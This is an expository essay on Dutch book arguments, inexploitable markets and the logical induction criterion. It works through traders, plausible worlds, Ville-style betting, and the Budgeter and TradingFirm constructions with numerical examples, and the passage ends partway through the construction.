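# Inexploitable Markets and Learners, and How One Trader Can Stand In for a Whole Class

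## Prices as beliefs and traders as critics

A forecaster is inexploitable, relative to a class of traders, if no trader in the class can make unlimited profit at limited risk by trading at prices equal to the forecaster's probabilities. The idea grew out of betting arguments that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used in the 1920s and 1930s to defend the laws of probability. Its modern form comes mainly from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Logical Induction* uses a kind of stock market to define a standard for good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

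### Probability as a price

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%. If we treat this probability as a price, the forecaster is offering to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a claim that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. We call such a claim a share. The other party decides whether to buy or sell, and how many shares.

Having to both buy and sell at its posted price gives the forecaster a reason to post what it believes. If it thinks rain is 70% likely but posts 60 cents, buyers will pay 60 cents for shares it values at 70. If it posts 80 cents, sellers will sell it shares for 10 cents more than it thinks they are worth. It expects to lose nothing on either kind of trade only if it posts 70 cents.

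De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, identified a person's degree of belief with the price, per dollar of stake, at which that person would bet. Ramsey had independently reached a similar view in a 1926 essay. Both noticed that some sets of prices are bad whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51. A bookie sells this person a $1 claim on each, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one claim pays, so the buyer spends $1.02 to receive $1.

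The general result covers each of the basic laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, shows how a trader can profit when prices violate any of them. If a statement has a negative price, the trader is paid to take a share of it. If a tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it will not") costs less than $1, the trader buys it, and if it costs more, the trader sells it. Under the remaining law, when A and B cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" must equal the price of A plus the price of B. Suppose A costs 30 cents, B costs 40 cents and "A or B" only 60. A trader sells one share of A and one of B for a total of 70 cents, then buys a share of "A or B" for 60. If A or B comes true, the trader receives $1 and owes $1, and if neither does, the trader receives and owes nothing, so the trader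 keeps the remaining 10 cents in every case.

De Finetti called prices coherent if no such book exists against them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved a converse in 1955, showing that if prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. So, for finitely many bets, prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

Philosophers have objected to this as an account of human rationality, with some reason. A person can refuse to bet, may value the fourth dollar differently from the first, or may never meet a clever bookie. Most of these objections don't apply here, because the obligation to trade is part of the set-up, not a claim about anyone's psychology. One that still applies is an observation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, that even a forecaster who must accept every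 bet may escape a loss from incoherent prices if finding the bets that exploit them requires knowing some very complicated logical truth.

### Why coherence asks too much

A forecaster who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably charge about 10 cents for a share in the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", but no coherent forecaster can. If the statement is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies it, and the laws of probability require its price to be at least as high as that of "1+1=2". If it is false, the same reasoning requires its price to be zero. Anyone who has computed the digit can therefore make a sure profit from the forecaster at 10 cents, but the profit shows only that this person has done a calculation that the forecaster hasn't.

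This is uncertainty about a logical fact. It differs from uncertainty about an unseen coin toss because enough thinking could settle the digit of π, while no amount of thinking will tell a person how the coin landed. The usual theory of probability covers uncertainty about the coin but doesn't cover uncertainty about the digit, since it assumes a reasoner who sees at once every consequence of what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call the Dutch book constraints "implausibly strong" for this reason.

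More effort would not close the gap entirely, because no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. Where a procedure does exist, it may be too slow to use. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives an example. A forum comment is weak authority, but the argument is short enough to check. The forecaster charges 1/(n+1) of a dollar for a share in each of n clauses of the form "p and not-q and r". A trader who buys one share of every clause spends n/(n+1) of a dollar, slightly under $1. The trader is sure to profit exactly when every assignment of truth values to the letters makes at least one clause true. Recognising the Dutch book therefore means recognising that the clauses joined by "or" form a tautology. That is as hard as showing that an instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, has no solution, and nobody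 knows a fast general method for doing so.

Waiving each constraint until someone has proved the implication behind it leaves the price before the proof undetermined, and that price was the original question. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, asked instead for a weaker version of the Dutch book test. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting the bookies' computing power. The forecaster may in principle be open to any number of Dutch books, so long as no such bookie can keep finding them. They thus adopt Kennedy and Chihara's objection as a working assumption, and don't count a mistake against the forecaster if finding it takes too much computation.

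### Markets, deductive processes and worlds

Start with a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Each sentence φ in the language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A market is a sequence of daily price lists that a single computer program can produce. The list for day n gives each sentence φ a price P<sub>n</sub>(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. The forecaster sets these prices, which represent what it believes that day, as distinct from what it could work out with more time.

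A deductive process, which is a growing list of sentences established as true, runs alongside the market. The list on day n, written D<sub>n</sub>, is finite and contains all the earlier lists. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. The forecaster can read the list, and part of its job is to give high prices to sentences long before they appear on it.

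Most shares are not conclusively settled on any particular day, so the paper uses worlds to value them in the meantime. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true and follows the usual rules for logical connectives. For example, "A and B" is true in it exactly when A and B are both true, and "not A" is true exactly when A is false.

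This test is deliberately lenient. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and even is mathematically impossible. But "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is even" are separate sentences, and the logic of "and", "or" and "not" doesn't make them contradict each other, so the world stays plausible until the deductive process lists something that excludes it. A stricter test would require the omniscience that the forecaster lacks, whereas a computer can check any finite part of a world against a finite list by simple Boolean algebra. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the list grows.

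### An order in full

A trader is a rule that each day turns the prices so far into an order to buy or sell shares at that day's prices. Suppose the market one day prices "the digit is odd" at 40 cents and "the digit is a 7" at 30 cents. For a trader based on the assumption that all ten digits are equally likely, the first is underpriced and the second heavily overpriced, so it buys 3 shares of the first and sells 2 of the second.

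The purchase costs 3 × 40 cents, or $1.20. The sale brings in 2 × 30 cents, or 60 cents, and leaves the trader owing $1 on each of the two shares if the digit turns out to be a 7. The net cost is 60 cents. With φ for "odd" and ψ for "a 7", Garrabrant and colleagues write such a holding as

−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ,

where the first term is cash. To value it in a world, put 1 for each sentence true in that world and 0 for each sentence false in it:

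| World | Cash | 3 shares of "odd" | 2 sold shares of "a 7" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd, and a 7 | −$0.60 | +$3.00 | −$2.00 | +$0.40 |
| odd, not a 7 | −$0.60 | +$3.00 | $0 | +$2.40 |
| not odd, but a 7 | −$0.60 | $0 | −$2.00 | −$2.60 |
| not odd, not a 7 | −$0.60 | $0 | $0 | −$0.60 |

At the market's prices, the holding is worth −0.60 + 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. Every order has value zero at the prices at which it was made, because the cash term offsets the cost of the shares. The trade is therefore fair according to the forecaster's probabilities, but at the trader's probabilities of 50% for "odd" and 10% for "a 7", it is worth 70 cents.

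Before the deductive process has listed anything relevant, all four rows are plausible, and the trader could be down as much as $2.60. Once it lists "if the digit is a 7, then it is odd", the third row is ruled out and the worst case improves to a loss of 60 cents. If it then lists "the digit is odd", only the first two rows remain, and the trader is ahead by at least 40 cents, even though no one has established which odd digit it is. If it had listed "the digit is not odd" instead, the trader would be down 60 cents for certain. Orders from different days are added together, cash to cash and shares to shares, and the value of the total in a plausible world is the trader's plausible net worth.

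The quantities 3 and 2 were fixed numbers, but in general they are formulas in the prices. One of the paper's examples trades a sentence φ against its double negation, "not not φ", which is true in the same plausible worlds. The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The quantity of each is the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 6. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, leaving the trader a profit of one cent. If the prices are equal, it doesn't trade. The paper requires all such formulas to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

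### Which traders count

These traders act as the bookies in the Dutch book argument, except that each now needs a program. A sequence of orders is computable if some program, given the day number n, always finishes and prints the order for day n. Such a program could still take a billion years to produce a single day's order. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to be efficiently computable, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 100. This limit can grow each day, but not exponentially. On day 100, the bound n² allows 10,000 steps, while an exponential bound like 2<sup>n</sup> would allow about 10<sup>30</sup>.

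The limit applies to writing the order down, and a trader can bet on a sentence without establishing whether it is true. "This program prints 0 when given the number n" takes a moment to write even if the program would run for centuries, so an efficiently computable trader can bet on questions far beyond its ability to answer. The limit does not have to be polynomial. The paper uses polynomials for mathematical convenience and notes that a stricter limit would yield "dumber" forecasters that run faster.

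There are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, but we can list them one after another. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all such strings by length, and alphabetically within each length. Many of these strings are gibberish, though, and many programs never finish. By Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, no program can weed out all the ones that don't. The standard remedy is to pair each program with each of the time limits n + 1, n² + 2, n³ + 3 and so on. If a program has not printed a proper order for day n when its time is up, the order for that day is to do nothing. Every pair then yields an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader appears, because its program is paired with some time limit that is long enough. The pairs can also be put in a single list, starting with the first program and first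 limit, then the first with the second and the second with the first, and so on.

Can one trader built from such a list represent the whole class, in the sense that it makes unlimited profit at limited risk in every market where some member of the class would? And can a forecaster set prices each day that this trader cannot beat?

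## What counts as exploiting a market

Both questions depend on what "unlimited profit at limited risk" means for a trader whose shares may take years to settle, or never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues define it in terms of the trader's plausible net worth.

### The definition

On day n, add up all the trader's orders so far and value the total in every world that is plausible on that day. Do this for every day, and collect all the resulting dollar amounts in one set:

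{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n },

where T<sub>i</sub> is the order for day i and W(…) is its value in the world W. The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

The lower bound limits the trader's risk. For some fixed sum b, the trader must never be down by more than b, on any day, in any world still plausible on that day. Losses count even in worlds that are later ruled out, so in the earlier example of a bet on a digit of π, the possible loss of $2.60 counts as risk although it arises only in a mathematically impossible world. This requirement excludes traders whose possible losses keep growing. Suppose a trader pays 50 cents every day for a share of an undecidable sentence, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute. After 100 days it is $50 up in some plausible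 worlds and $50 down in others, and both figures keep growing, so it does not exploit the market.

The other half requires that, for every target, there is a day and a plausible world in which the trader's net worth exceeds it. This excludes traders whose gains never exceed some fixed level.

A trader's losses must stay within the limit in every plausible world, but it needs to reach each profit target in only one, which may be a different world for each target. The definition therefore uses the worst case for risks and the best case for gains, and using the best case is more debatable.

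A market is inexploitable relative to a class of traders if no trader in the class exploits it. When the class consists of all efficiently computable traders, Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement the logical induction criterion, and a computable market that meets it is a logical inductor. Enlarging the class can only make the requirement harder to meet. Exploitability also depends on the deductive process, which determines which worlds are plausible, so the same prices may be exploitable relative to one process and not another. Exploitation is a property of the whole infinite sequence of trades, so no finite record of trading can establish it or rule it out.

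### Gains that continue and gains that stop

In Garrabrant and colleagues' first example, a forecaster sells shares of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and could still lose all of it, because its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. The listing on day 10 rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares are now worth $10, which puts it $5 ahead. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without further risk, so it exploits the market.

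It would still do so even if the sentence did not appear on the list until day 10,000,000. Before then, the trader would have been down almost $5 million in the worst plausible world, but that loss is finite, and the definition sets no maximum for b.

A trader can exploit a market even if none of the sentences it buys is ever proved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Until the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", both might be false, and the trader could lose the $5. Afterwards, at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can repeat the purchase every day, its net worth grows without limit. In the simplest case, ψ is "not φ" for some undecidable φ, and the trader runs no risk because one of the two is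 true in every plausible world from the first day.

Under the definition, a pair of shares worth at least $1 in every plausible world counts the same as a dollar, even if nobody ever pays this trader anything. The trader can stake the pair on something else and still stay within its loss limit.

Suppose that one day a forecaster sells an already proved theorem for 1 cent. A trader buys a million shares, gains $990,000 and never trades again. Its net worth never exceeds $990,000, so it does not exploit the market. The size of a one-off gain depends on how many shares the trader chose to order, so there is no natural threshold above which a single gain should count as exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. In their example, every price is set to zero on the 23rd day, and the market still meets the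 criterion. The drawback is that inexploitability alone puts no limit on how badly a forecaster does in its first year, or its first million years.

A trader can also win every bet and still fail the test. Suppose it buys theorems at 50 cents before the deductive process has listed them. It spends $1 on the first batch, $10 on the second, $100 on the third, and so on, waiting for each batch to appear on the list before it buys the next. Every stake doubles:

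| Batch | Amount spent | Worst plausible net worth before listing | Net worth after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | −$1 | +$1 |
| 2 | $10 | −$9 | +$11 |
| 3 | $100 | −$89 | +$111 |
| 4 | $1,000 | −$889 | +$1,111 |

The figures in the third column have no lower bound, so this trader does not exploit the market.

The definition should limit a trader's losses, because without a limit even correct prices would count as exploitable. Suppose a gambler with unlimited credit bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss. If he loses $1, $2 and $4, he is $7 down, and winning the next bet of $8 puts him $1 ahead. He eventually wins with probability 1 and can then start again, so he can make unlimited profit from fair odds.

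The forecaster who keeps selling theorems at half price can still be exploited. A more cautious trader can buy from the same batches but spend only $1 on each batch. It gains $1 per batch and is never down by more than $1, so it exploits the market.

### Rich only in worlds that nobody rules out

The hardest case is a market where the price of a sentence φ falls towards zero although the deductive process never refutes φ. A trader with a total budget of $1 spends 50 cents when the price first drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it first drops below 25 cents, and so on, each time spending half of what remains and getting at least one share. After ten purchases it has spent just under $1 and owns at least ten shares. It is down by just under $1 in worlds where φ is false and up by more than $9 in worlds where φ is true, and some world where φ is true is always plausible. The trader keeps adding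 shares as the price falls, so it exploits the market, because its possible gain grows without limit while its loss stays below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to explain a result they call non-dogmatism. If no efficiently computable trader exploits a market, the price of a sentence cannot tend to zero unless the axioms refute the sentence, and it cannot tend to $1 unless they prove it. (A trader who buys the moment a price crosses a threshold breaks the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices, so the full proof uses one who phases its purchases in.)

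The trader's wealth can be very hypothetical. Suppose φ is "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", where Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute φ unless it is inconsistent. The trader therefore grows rich in worlds where φ is true, though few mathematicians would say that the trader had made any money. To avoid exploitation, the forecaster must still keep the price of φ above some positive amount forever.

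The argument for counting it anyway comes from a maxim that the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell, which says that a reasonable person gives probability 0 or 1 only to logical falsehoods and truths. Someone who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from either value. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the maxim to sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. This also has a practical use, because mathematicians may later want to adopt φ as a new axiom. They would then need the forecaster's probabilities conditional on φ. Each is the price of "φ and χ" divided by the price of φ, and this ratio is of little use if φ has no probability left.

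Counting gains this generously also rules out some forecasters that look excellent. The forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* gives a short proof that a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change. Imagine an infinite string of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. For each m there are 2<sup>m</sup> sentences of the form "the first m bits are such-and-such", and exactly one of them is true. If their prices do not add up to $1, a trader can exploit the market by repeating a Dutch book. Otherwise, at least one of them costs no more than 1/2<sup>m</sup> of a dollar.

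The trader works through all the sentences for all values of m. Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it is never down by more than $1. But when it comes to the cheapest sentence about the first 20 bits, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, and in a world where that sentence is true it is a millionaire. The peaks grow without limit as m grows. (The post also builds such a string out of undecidable sentences of arithmetic. A commenter found a slip in that construction and described a repair.)

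A logical inductor's prices converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limits obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1. A forecaster that posted these limiting prices from the first day would therefore be exploitable, even though it would price every theorem correctly.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition. One would count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds in which it grows rich without limit have positive probability under some suitable measure. The other would require the trader's net worth in such a world to tend to infinity. The trader just described would not meet this requirement, because its net worth is usually −$1 and only occasionally reaches a peak.

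Neither proposal seems to be enough alone. Against the first, suppose the constant prices treat the bits as fair coin tosses, so that every string of m bits costs 1/2<sup>m</sup>. The trader eventually reaches every string, so in every plausible world there is, for each m, a day on which it holds 2<sup>m</sup> winning shares. The set of worlds in which its peaks are unlimited then has probability 1. Against the second, a reply to the post sketches a trader that spends 50 cents on "A", 25 cents on "A and B", and so on, choosing the sentences so that the nth conjunction costs at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> of a dollar. It spends at most $1 and gets at least one share of each conjunction, so its net worth tends to infinity in a world where all of them are true. The reply does not verify that this trader's orders are continuous.

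If exploitation requires both conditions at once, constant prices are not exploitable, provided that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1. Such prices can be treated as probabilities over worlds. Every order is worth zero at the prices at which the trader made it, so the trader's net worth averages zero across worlds on every day. If that net worth also never falls below −b, it cannot tend to infinity in a set of worlds with positive probability. However, if the measure comes from the market's own limiting prices, a sentence whose price falls to zero has probability zero. The trader who spends $1 on φ would then no longer count as exploiting the market either, and the criterion would no longer guarantee non-dogmatism.

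Abram Demski, who has worked on logical induction, has reported unpublished work on a weaker criterion that permits constant prices. He credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. As Demski recalled the result, if a rule for turning whatever the deductive process has listed so far into prices meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process, it also meets the original criterion. The weaker criterion would therefore newly admit only forecasters fitted to a particular deductive process, which amounts to giving them the theorems in advance. Demski allowed that the theorem might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that he had not written it up. If he is right, the choice of definition makes little difference for a forecaster that has to learn from whatever list it gets.

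"Exploit" is still a strong word for what a trader does when it loses up to $1 in some worlds and may never collect anything in the others. The forum post separates a "no arbitrage" condition, which prevents traders from gaining in every possible world, from an "Occamian" condition, which prevents the forecaster from severely underpricing anything. The second condition covers the trader who buys φ. That part of the definition can reasonably be read as a demand for open-mindedness, which Garrabrant and colleagues express in the same terms as the demand not to lose money.

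### Sure profits

Economists usually look for arbitrage, a chance to gain without risk and without putting any money down. A Dutch book is an arbitrage in this sense. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, distinguishes a market without arbitrage from the much stronger idea of a trader who is sure to profit in every market by a fixed date.

A trader can take some risk and still exploit a market, but its potential gains must be unlimited, so exploitation differs from arbitrage and neither includes the other. Buying a million shares of a proved theorem at 1 cent each is arbitrage, but the profit is finite, so it isn't exploitation. Spending $1 in total on an undecidable sentence as its price falls to zero counts as exploitation, even though the trader risks losing the dollar. Banning all arbitrage would also mean requiring logical omniscience again.

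### Capital that starts at $1 and never runs out

An idea closer to exploitation goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville, whose work Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later built into a general approach to probability. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes it as a game. A forecaster announces a probability p for some event. A player called Skeptic, who starts with $1, then buys or sells any number s of shares at that price. Everyone then learns whether the event happened, and Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p), where y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain and Skeptic buys two shares. Skeptic's capital rises from $1 to $2.40 if it rains and falls to 40 cents if it doesn't. The only restriction is that Skeptic's bets must never allow its capital to become negative, whatever the other players do. The more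 Skeptic multiplies its capital, the stronger the evidence that the forecasts are bad.

A limit on a trader's losses can be converted into starting capital. Suppose a trader can never be more than $5 down. If we add $5 to its running total of gains and losses, we get the wealth of a bettor who starts with $5 and never goes into debt. When the trader is up $45, the bettor has multiplied its capital by ten. If the limit is b, the bettor starts with b, and its wealth is unlimited exactly when the trader's profit is. Svozil proves that this correspondence is exact for a simple market in which the price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each period.

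Unlike a trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, Skeptic learns the result of each bet before making the next, so its wealth is a single number that does not vary from one plausible world to another. Skeptic must also be safe against every possible sequence of events, while an exploiting trader needs to stay within its limit only in the market it actually faces.

If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, every bet is fair, and the bettor's average wealth over all possible outcomes stays where it started. A capital process like this is called a martingale. If the bettor starts with $5 and stops if it ever reaches $50, its chance of getting there is at most 1/10. A higher chance would push its average wealth above $5, because its wealth is never negative. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever multiplying one's capital by K is at most 1/K, a result known as Ville's inequality.

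Since this holds for every K, the chance of unlimited wealth is zero. Doubling the stake after each loss does not get around this, because a long enough losing streak would put the gambler in debt. Vovk and colleagues also cite a converse, Ville's theorem. For any event whose probability under the forecasts is less than ε, some betting strategy starts with $1, never goes into debt, and ends up with more than 1/ε dollars if the event happens. So a statistical test that rejects the forecasts when something improbable happens can take the form of a bet.

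This gives a good reason for combining limited loss with unlimited gain when the events are random. The support is weaker for mathematical statements, where only the form of the test carries over. The 87,653rd digit of π, for example, has only one value, so there are no true probabilities to which Ville's inequality could apply.

Svozil connects the same test with randomness. A sequence of coin tosses is computably random if no computable trader with limited credit makes unlimited gains by betting on it at fair-coin prices. Here the traders test the sequence of outcomes against fixed prices, whereas in a test of inexploitability they test the prices against fixed facts.

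### Keeping the winnings

Unlimited wealth in Ville's sense may not last. A bettor's capital might climb to $1,000, fall to a cent, climb to $1 million, fall to a cent again, and so on, with ever higher peaks. The capital has no upper bound, but the bettor is repeatedly almost broke.

A simple saving rule fixes this. The saver starts with $1 in a betting account and copies the original bettor, staking the same fraction of the account that the bettor stakes of its capital. Whenever the account reaches $2 or more, the saver moves everything above $1 into savings and never bets with it again. The account doubles whenever the original bettor's capital doubles from its level at the last transfer, and this keeps happening because that capital has no upper bound. Suppose the original capital doubles ten times, from $1 to $1,024, and then collapses to a cent. The saver has put away $10 and loses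 less than the $1 still in the account. The saver's wealth grows much more slowly than the original bettor's peaks, but it tends to infinity because the savings never shrink. Vovk and colleagues mention that there are standard ways of making this kind of improvement.

The rule depends on bets being settled, so that a gain is cash the bettor can put aside. It hardly matters, then, whether we require Skeptic's wealth to have unlimited peaks or to tend to infinity, since a strategy that achieves the first can be turned into one that achieves the second. The trader who exploits constant prices has no such cash. On its best days it holds shares that would be worth $1 million in some plausible world, but if it sells them it gets back only the $1 it paid. The two requirements therefore differ for a trader in unsettled sentences, which is why the second proposal for weakening the definition excludes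 the trader who exploits constant prices.

### Profit in proportion to time

The trader who buys "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day eventually makes 50 cents a day, so its profit grows in proportion to time. A trader can also exploit a market with profit that grows more slowly. Suppose a forecaster's price for a proved theorem on day n is 1/n dollars below $1. A trader who buys one share a day gains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars. This sum has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market, even though it makes only about $14 in the first million days and its average profit per day tends to zero.

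In this example the trader could raise its profit to $1 a day by ordering n shares on day n, because shares in a theorem already on the list carry no risk. When the outcome is still open, larger orders risk larger losses, so the loss limit may leave the trader with only the slow kind of profit.

An inexploitable forecaster must not keep losing money forever, even if its average daily loss shrinks to zero. Researchers who measure a learner by its regret usually require only that it prevent traders from profiting in proportion to time, which still allows such losses.

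## Building one trader from a whole class

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a single trader, TradingFirm, that can represent the whole class of efficiently computable traders. It trades a scaled-down version of every trader's orders at once. If any trader in the class makes unlimited profit, so does the firm's small stake in it. The firm also has a stake in every reckless and incompetent trader, so the difficulty is keeping their combined losses within a fixed sum.

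### Listing the traders and delaying their start

The firm starts from the list described earlier, which pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. Trader k is the kth pair on the list.

The list is very redundant, because the same program appears with many different limits, and many different programs output the same orders. Most of the traders on it are useless. Some never trade, and others sell theorems for a cent. The firm doesn't try to pick out the good ones, and it couldn't do so reliably, because no finite record of trading can establish that a trader exploits the market.

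A firm that has to produce an order each day can run only finitely many programs a day, so it ignores trader k until day k. On day 1 it runs only trader 1, on day 2 it runs traders 1 and 2, and so on.

A trader that starts late can miss only a fixed amount of profit. In any world, an order can gain or lose at most the sum of its cash and share quantities, all counted as positive. For the earlier order −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ, that sum is $5.60. Adding these sums for all of trader k's orders before day k gives a fixed amount c, and the late starter's net worth always stays within c of the original's. A change of at most c cannot create or remove a lower or upper bound on net worth, so a trader that exploits the market still exploits it after a late start.

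### Putting a trader on a budget

A procedure called Budgeter controls the losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and produces a budgeted copy of the trader. On day n, the copy does nothing if on some earlier day the original was down by b or more in a world plausible on that day. Otherwise, the copy takes the original's order T<sub>n</sub> and multiplies it by the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day n, of

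1 / max(1, −W(T<sub>n</sub>) / (b + W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n−1</sub>))).

Here b + W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n−1</sub>) is the money the trader has left in world W if it started with b dollars, and −W(T<sub>n</sub>) is the amount today's order would lose in that world. The expression equals 1 if the trader can afford the loss, and ½ if the loss is twice the money left. Taking the smallest value makes the order affordable in every plausible world.

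Suppose a trader starts with the earlier order −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ, which loses $2.60 in a world where the digit is a 7 but not odd. On a budget of $2, Budgeter multiplies the order by 2/2.60, or about 0.77. The copy buys about 2.31 shares of "odd" and sells about 1.54 of "a 7", and it loses exactly $2 in that world. On a budget of $3, the copy places the full order. It also places the full order on a budget of $2 if the deductive process has already listed "if the digit is a 7, then it is odd", because the worst plausible loss is then only 60 cents.

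A scaled-down order is always the copy's last. Budgeter shrinks an order only when the full order would take the original below −b in some plausible world, and the copy places no orders after the day its original reaches or passes that limit. Until that day, if it ever comes, the copy's orders match the original's exactly.

The copy can therefore never lose more than b. Until its last order, it has the same holdings as the original, and these are worth more than −b in every plausible world. The last order loses at most the money that is left. After that, the holdings never change and the set of plausible worlds only shrinks, so the holdings' lowest value across those worlds cannot fall.

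If the original is never down by as much as b, Budgeter never changes its orders. A trader that exploits a market has some limit on its losses, so for any whole number b above that limit, the copy with budget b is identical to the original and exploits the market too.

Budgeter can take away most of the future profit of a trader that exceeds its budget. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) describes Budgeter as limiting a trader's possible losses without affecting its possible wins, but this is true only of a trader that stays within its budget. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that buys shares of a sentence φ whenever the price is low and sells them whenever it is high, trading 10 shares the first time, then 100, then 1,000. Suppose the price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents, φ remains undecided, and the trader buys each batch in one order. Without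 Budgeter, the trader makes $2 on the first batch and $20 on the second, then spends $400 on the third.

A copy with a budget of $50 follows the original trader through the first two batches and is $22 ahead. It can then afford to lose $72, so it buys 180 shares instead of 1,000, then stops trading and never sells them. From then on it is $50 down in worlds where φ is false and $130 up in worlds where φ is true.

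Budgeter protects the firm from this trader but doesn't make the trader exploit the market. For that, the class has to contain a more careful trader, such as one that never holds more than one share of φ. That trader makes 20 cents each time the price rises from 40 to 60 and is never down by more than 40 cents. It can keep trading this way on a budget of $1 for as long as the price keeps moving.

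The copy must meet two further conditions to count as a trader. First, a program must be able to compute its orders, even though there are infinitely many plausible worlds. It can, because the trader's net worth depends only on the truth values of the sentences it has traded, so the program only has to check a finite table. Second, the orders must vary continuously with the day's prices. Budgeter meets this condition by scaling orders by a factor that changes gradually with the prices. Cancelling any order that might exceed the budget would break it, because a tiny price change could then switch off a large order. The decision to stop is yes-or-no, but it doesn't break continuity because it depends only on earlier days, whose prices are already fixed.

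### Why the firm needs budgets, and many of them

Suppose a firm without budgets represents just two traders. Trader 1 is the earlier trader, which buys one share of "1+1=2" a day for 50 cents in a market where the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. Trader 2 sells n shares of it on day n. If the firm gives trader 1 a weight of ½ and trader 2 a weight of ¼, then by day 100 trader 1 is $50 ahead, trader 2 is $2,525 behind, and the firm has lost $606.25. Reducing trader 2's weight only postpones the problem, because trader 2's losses grow with the square of the number of days, while trader 1's gains grow linearly. The firm's net worth has no lower bound for any fixed positive weights, so the firm fails to exploit the market even though trader 1 does.

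Giving every trader the same budget would solve this problem and create another. Suppose the trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" each day is third on the list, so it starts on day 3. By day 9 it has spent $3.50 on seven shares, all of which are worthless in some plausible worlds. A copy with a budget of $1 buys two shares and stops, one day before the deductive process lists anything that would have saved it or a week before; the timing makes no difference. Copies with larger budgets last longer:

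| Budget | Shares bought by day 9 | Profit in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $1 |
| $2 | 4 | $2 |
| $3 | 6 | $3 |
| $4 or more | 7 | unlimited |

If the sentence first appeared on the list on day 10,000,000, the trader would need a budget of $4,999,999. No single budget is enough for this trader in every market, and nobody can say in advance how much it will need, so the firm runs a copy of each trader under every whole-dollar budget.

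The class of all efficiently computable traders offers a way around this. If a trader exploits a market and never loses as much as $5 million, then a second trader that places the same orders divided by 5 million also exploits the market and never loses as much as $1. The second trader is efficiently computable too, so it is also on the list, and a firm that gave every trader a budget of $1 would still exploit every market that some member exploits. But running each trader with every budget makes the construction work for any class whose members we can list, even if the class doesn't contain scaled-down versions of them.

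### Adding up infinitely many copies

The firm gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. Its order for day n is the sum, over all k and b, of

2<sup>−k−b</sup> × (the order for day n of trader k's copy with budget b).

The copy of trader 1 with a budget of $1 has weight 1/4, and the copy of trader 3 with a budget of $4 has weight 1/128. All the weights add up to 1.

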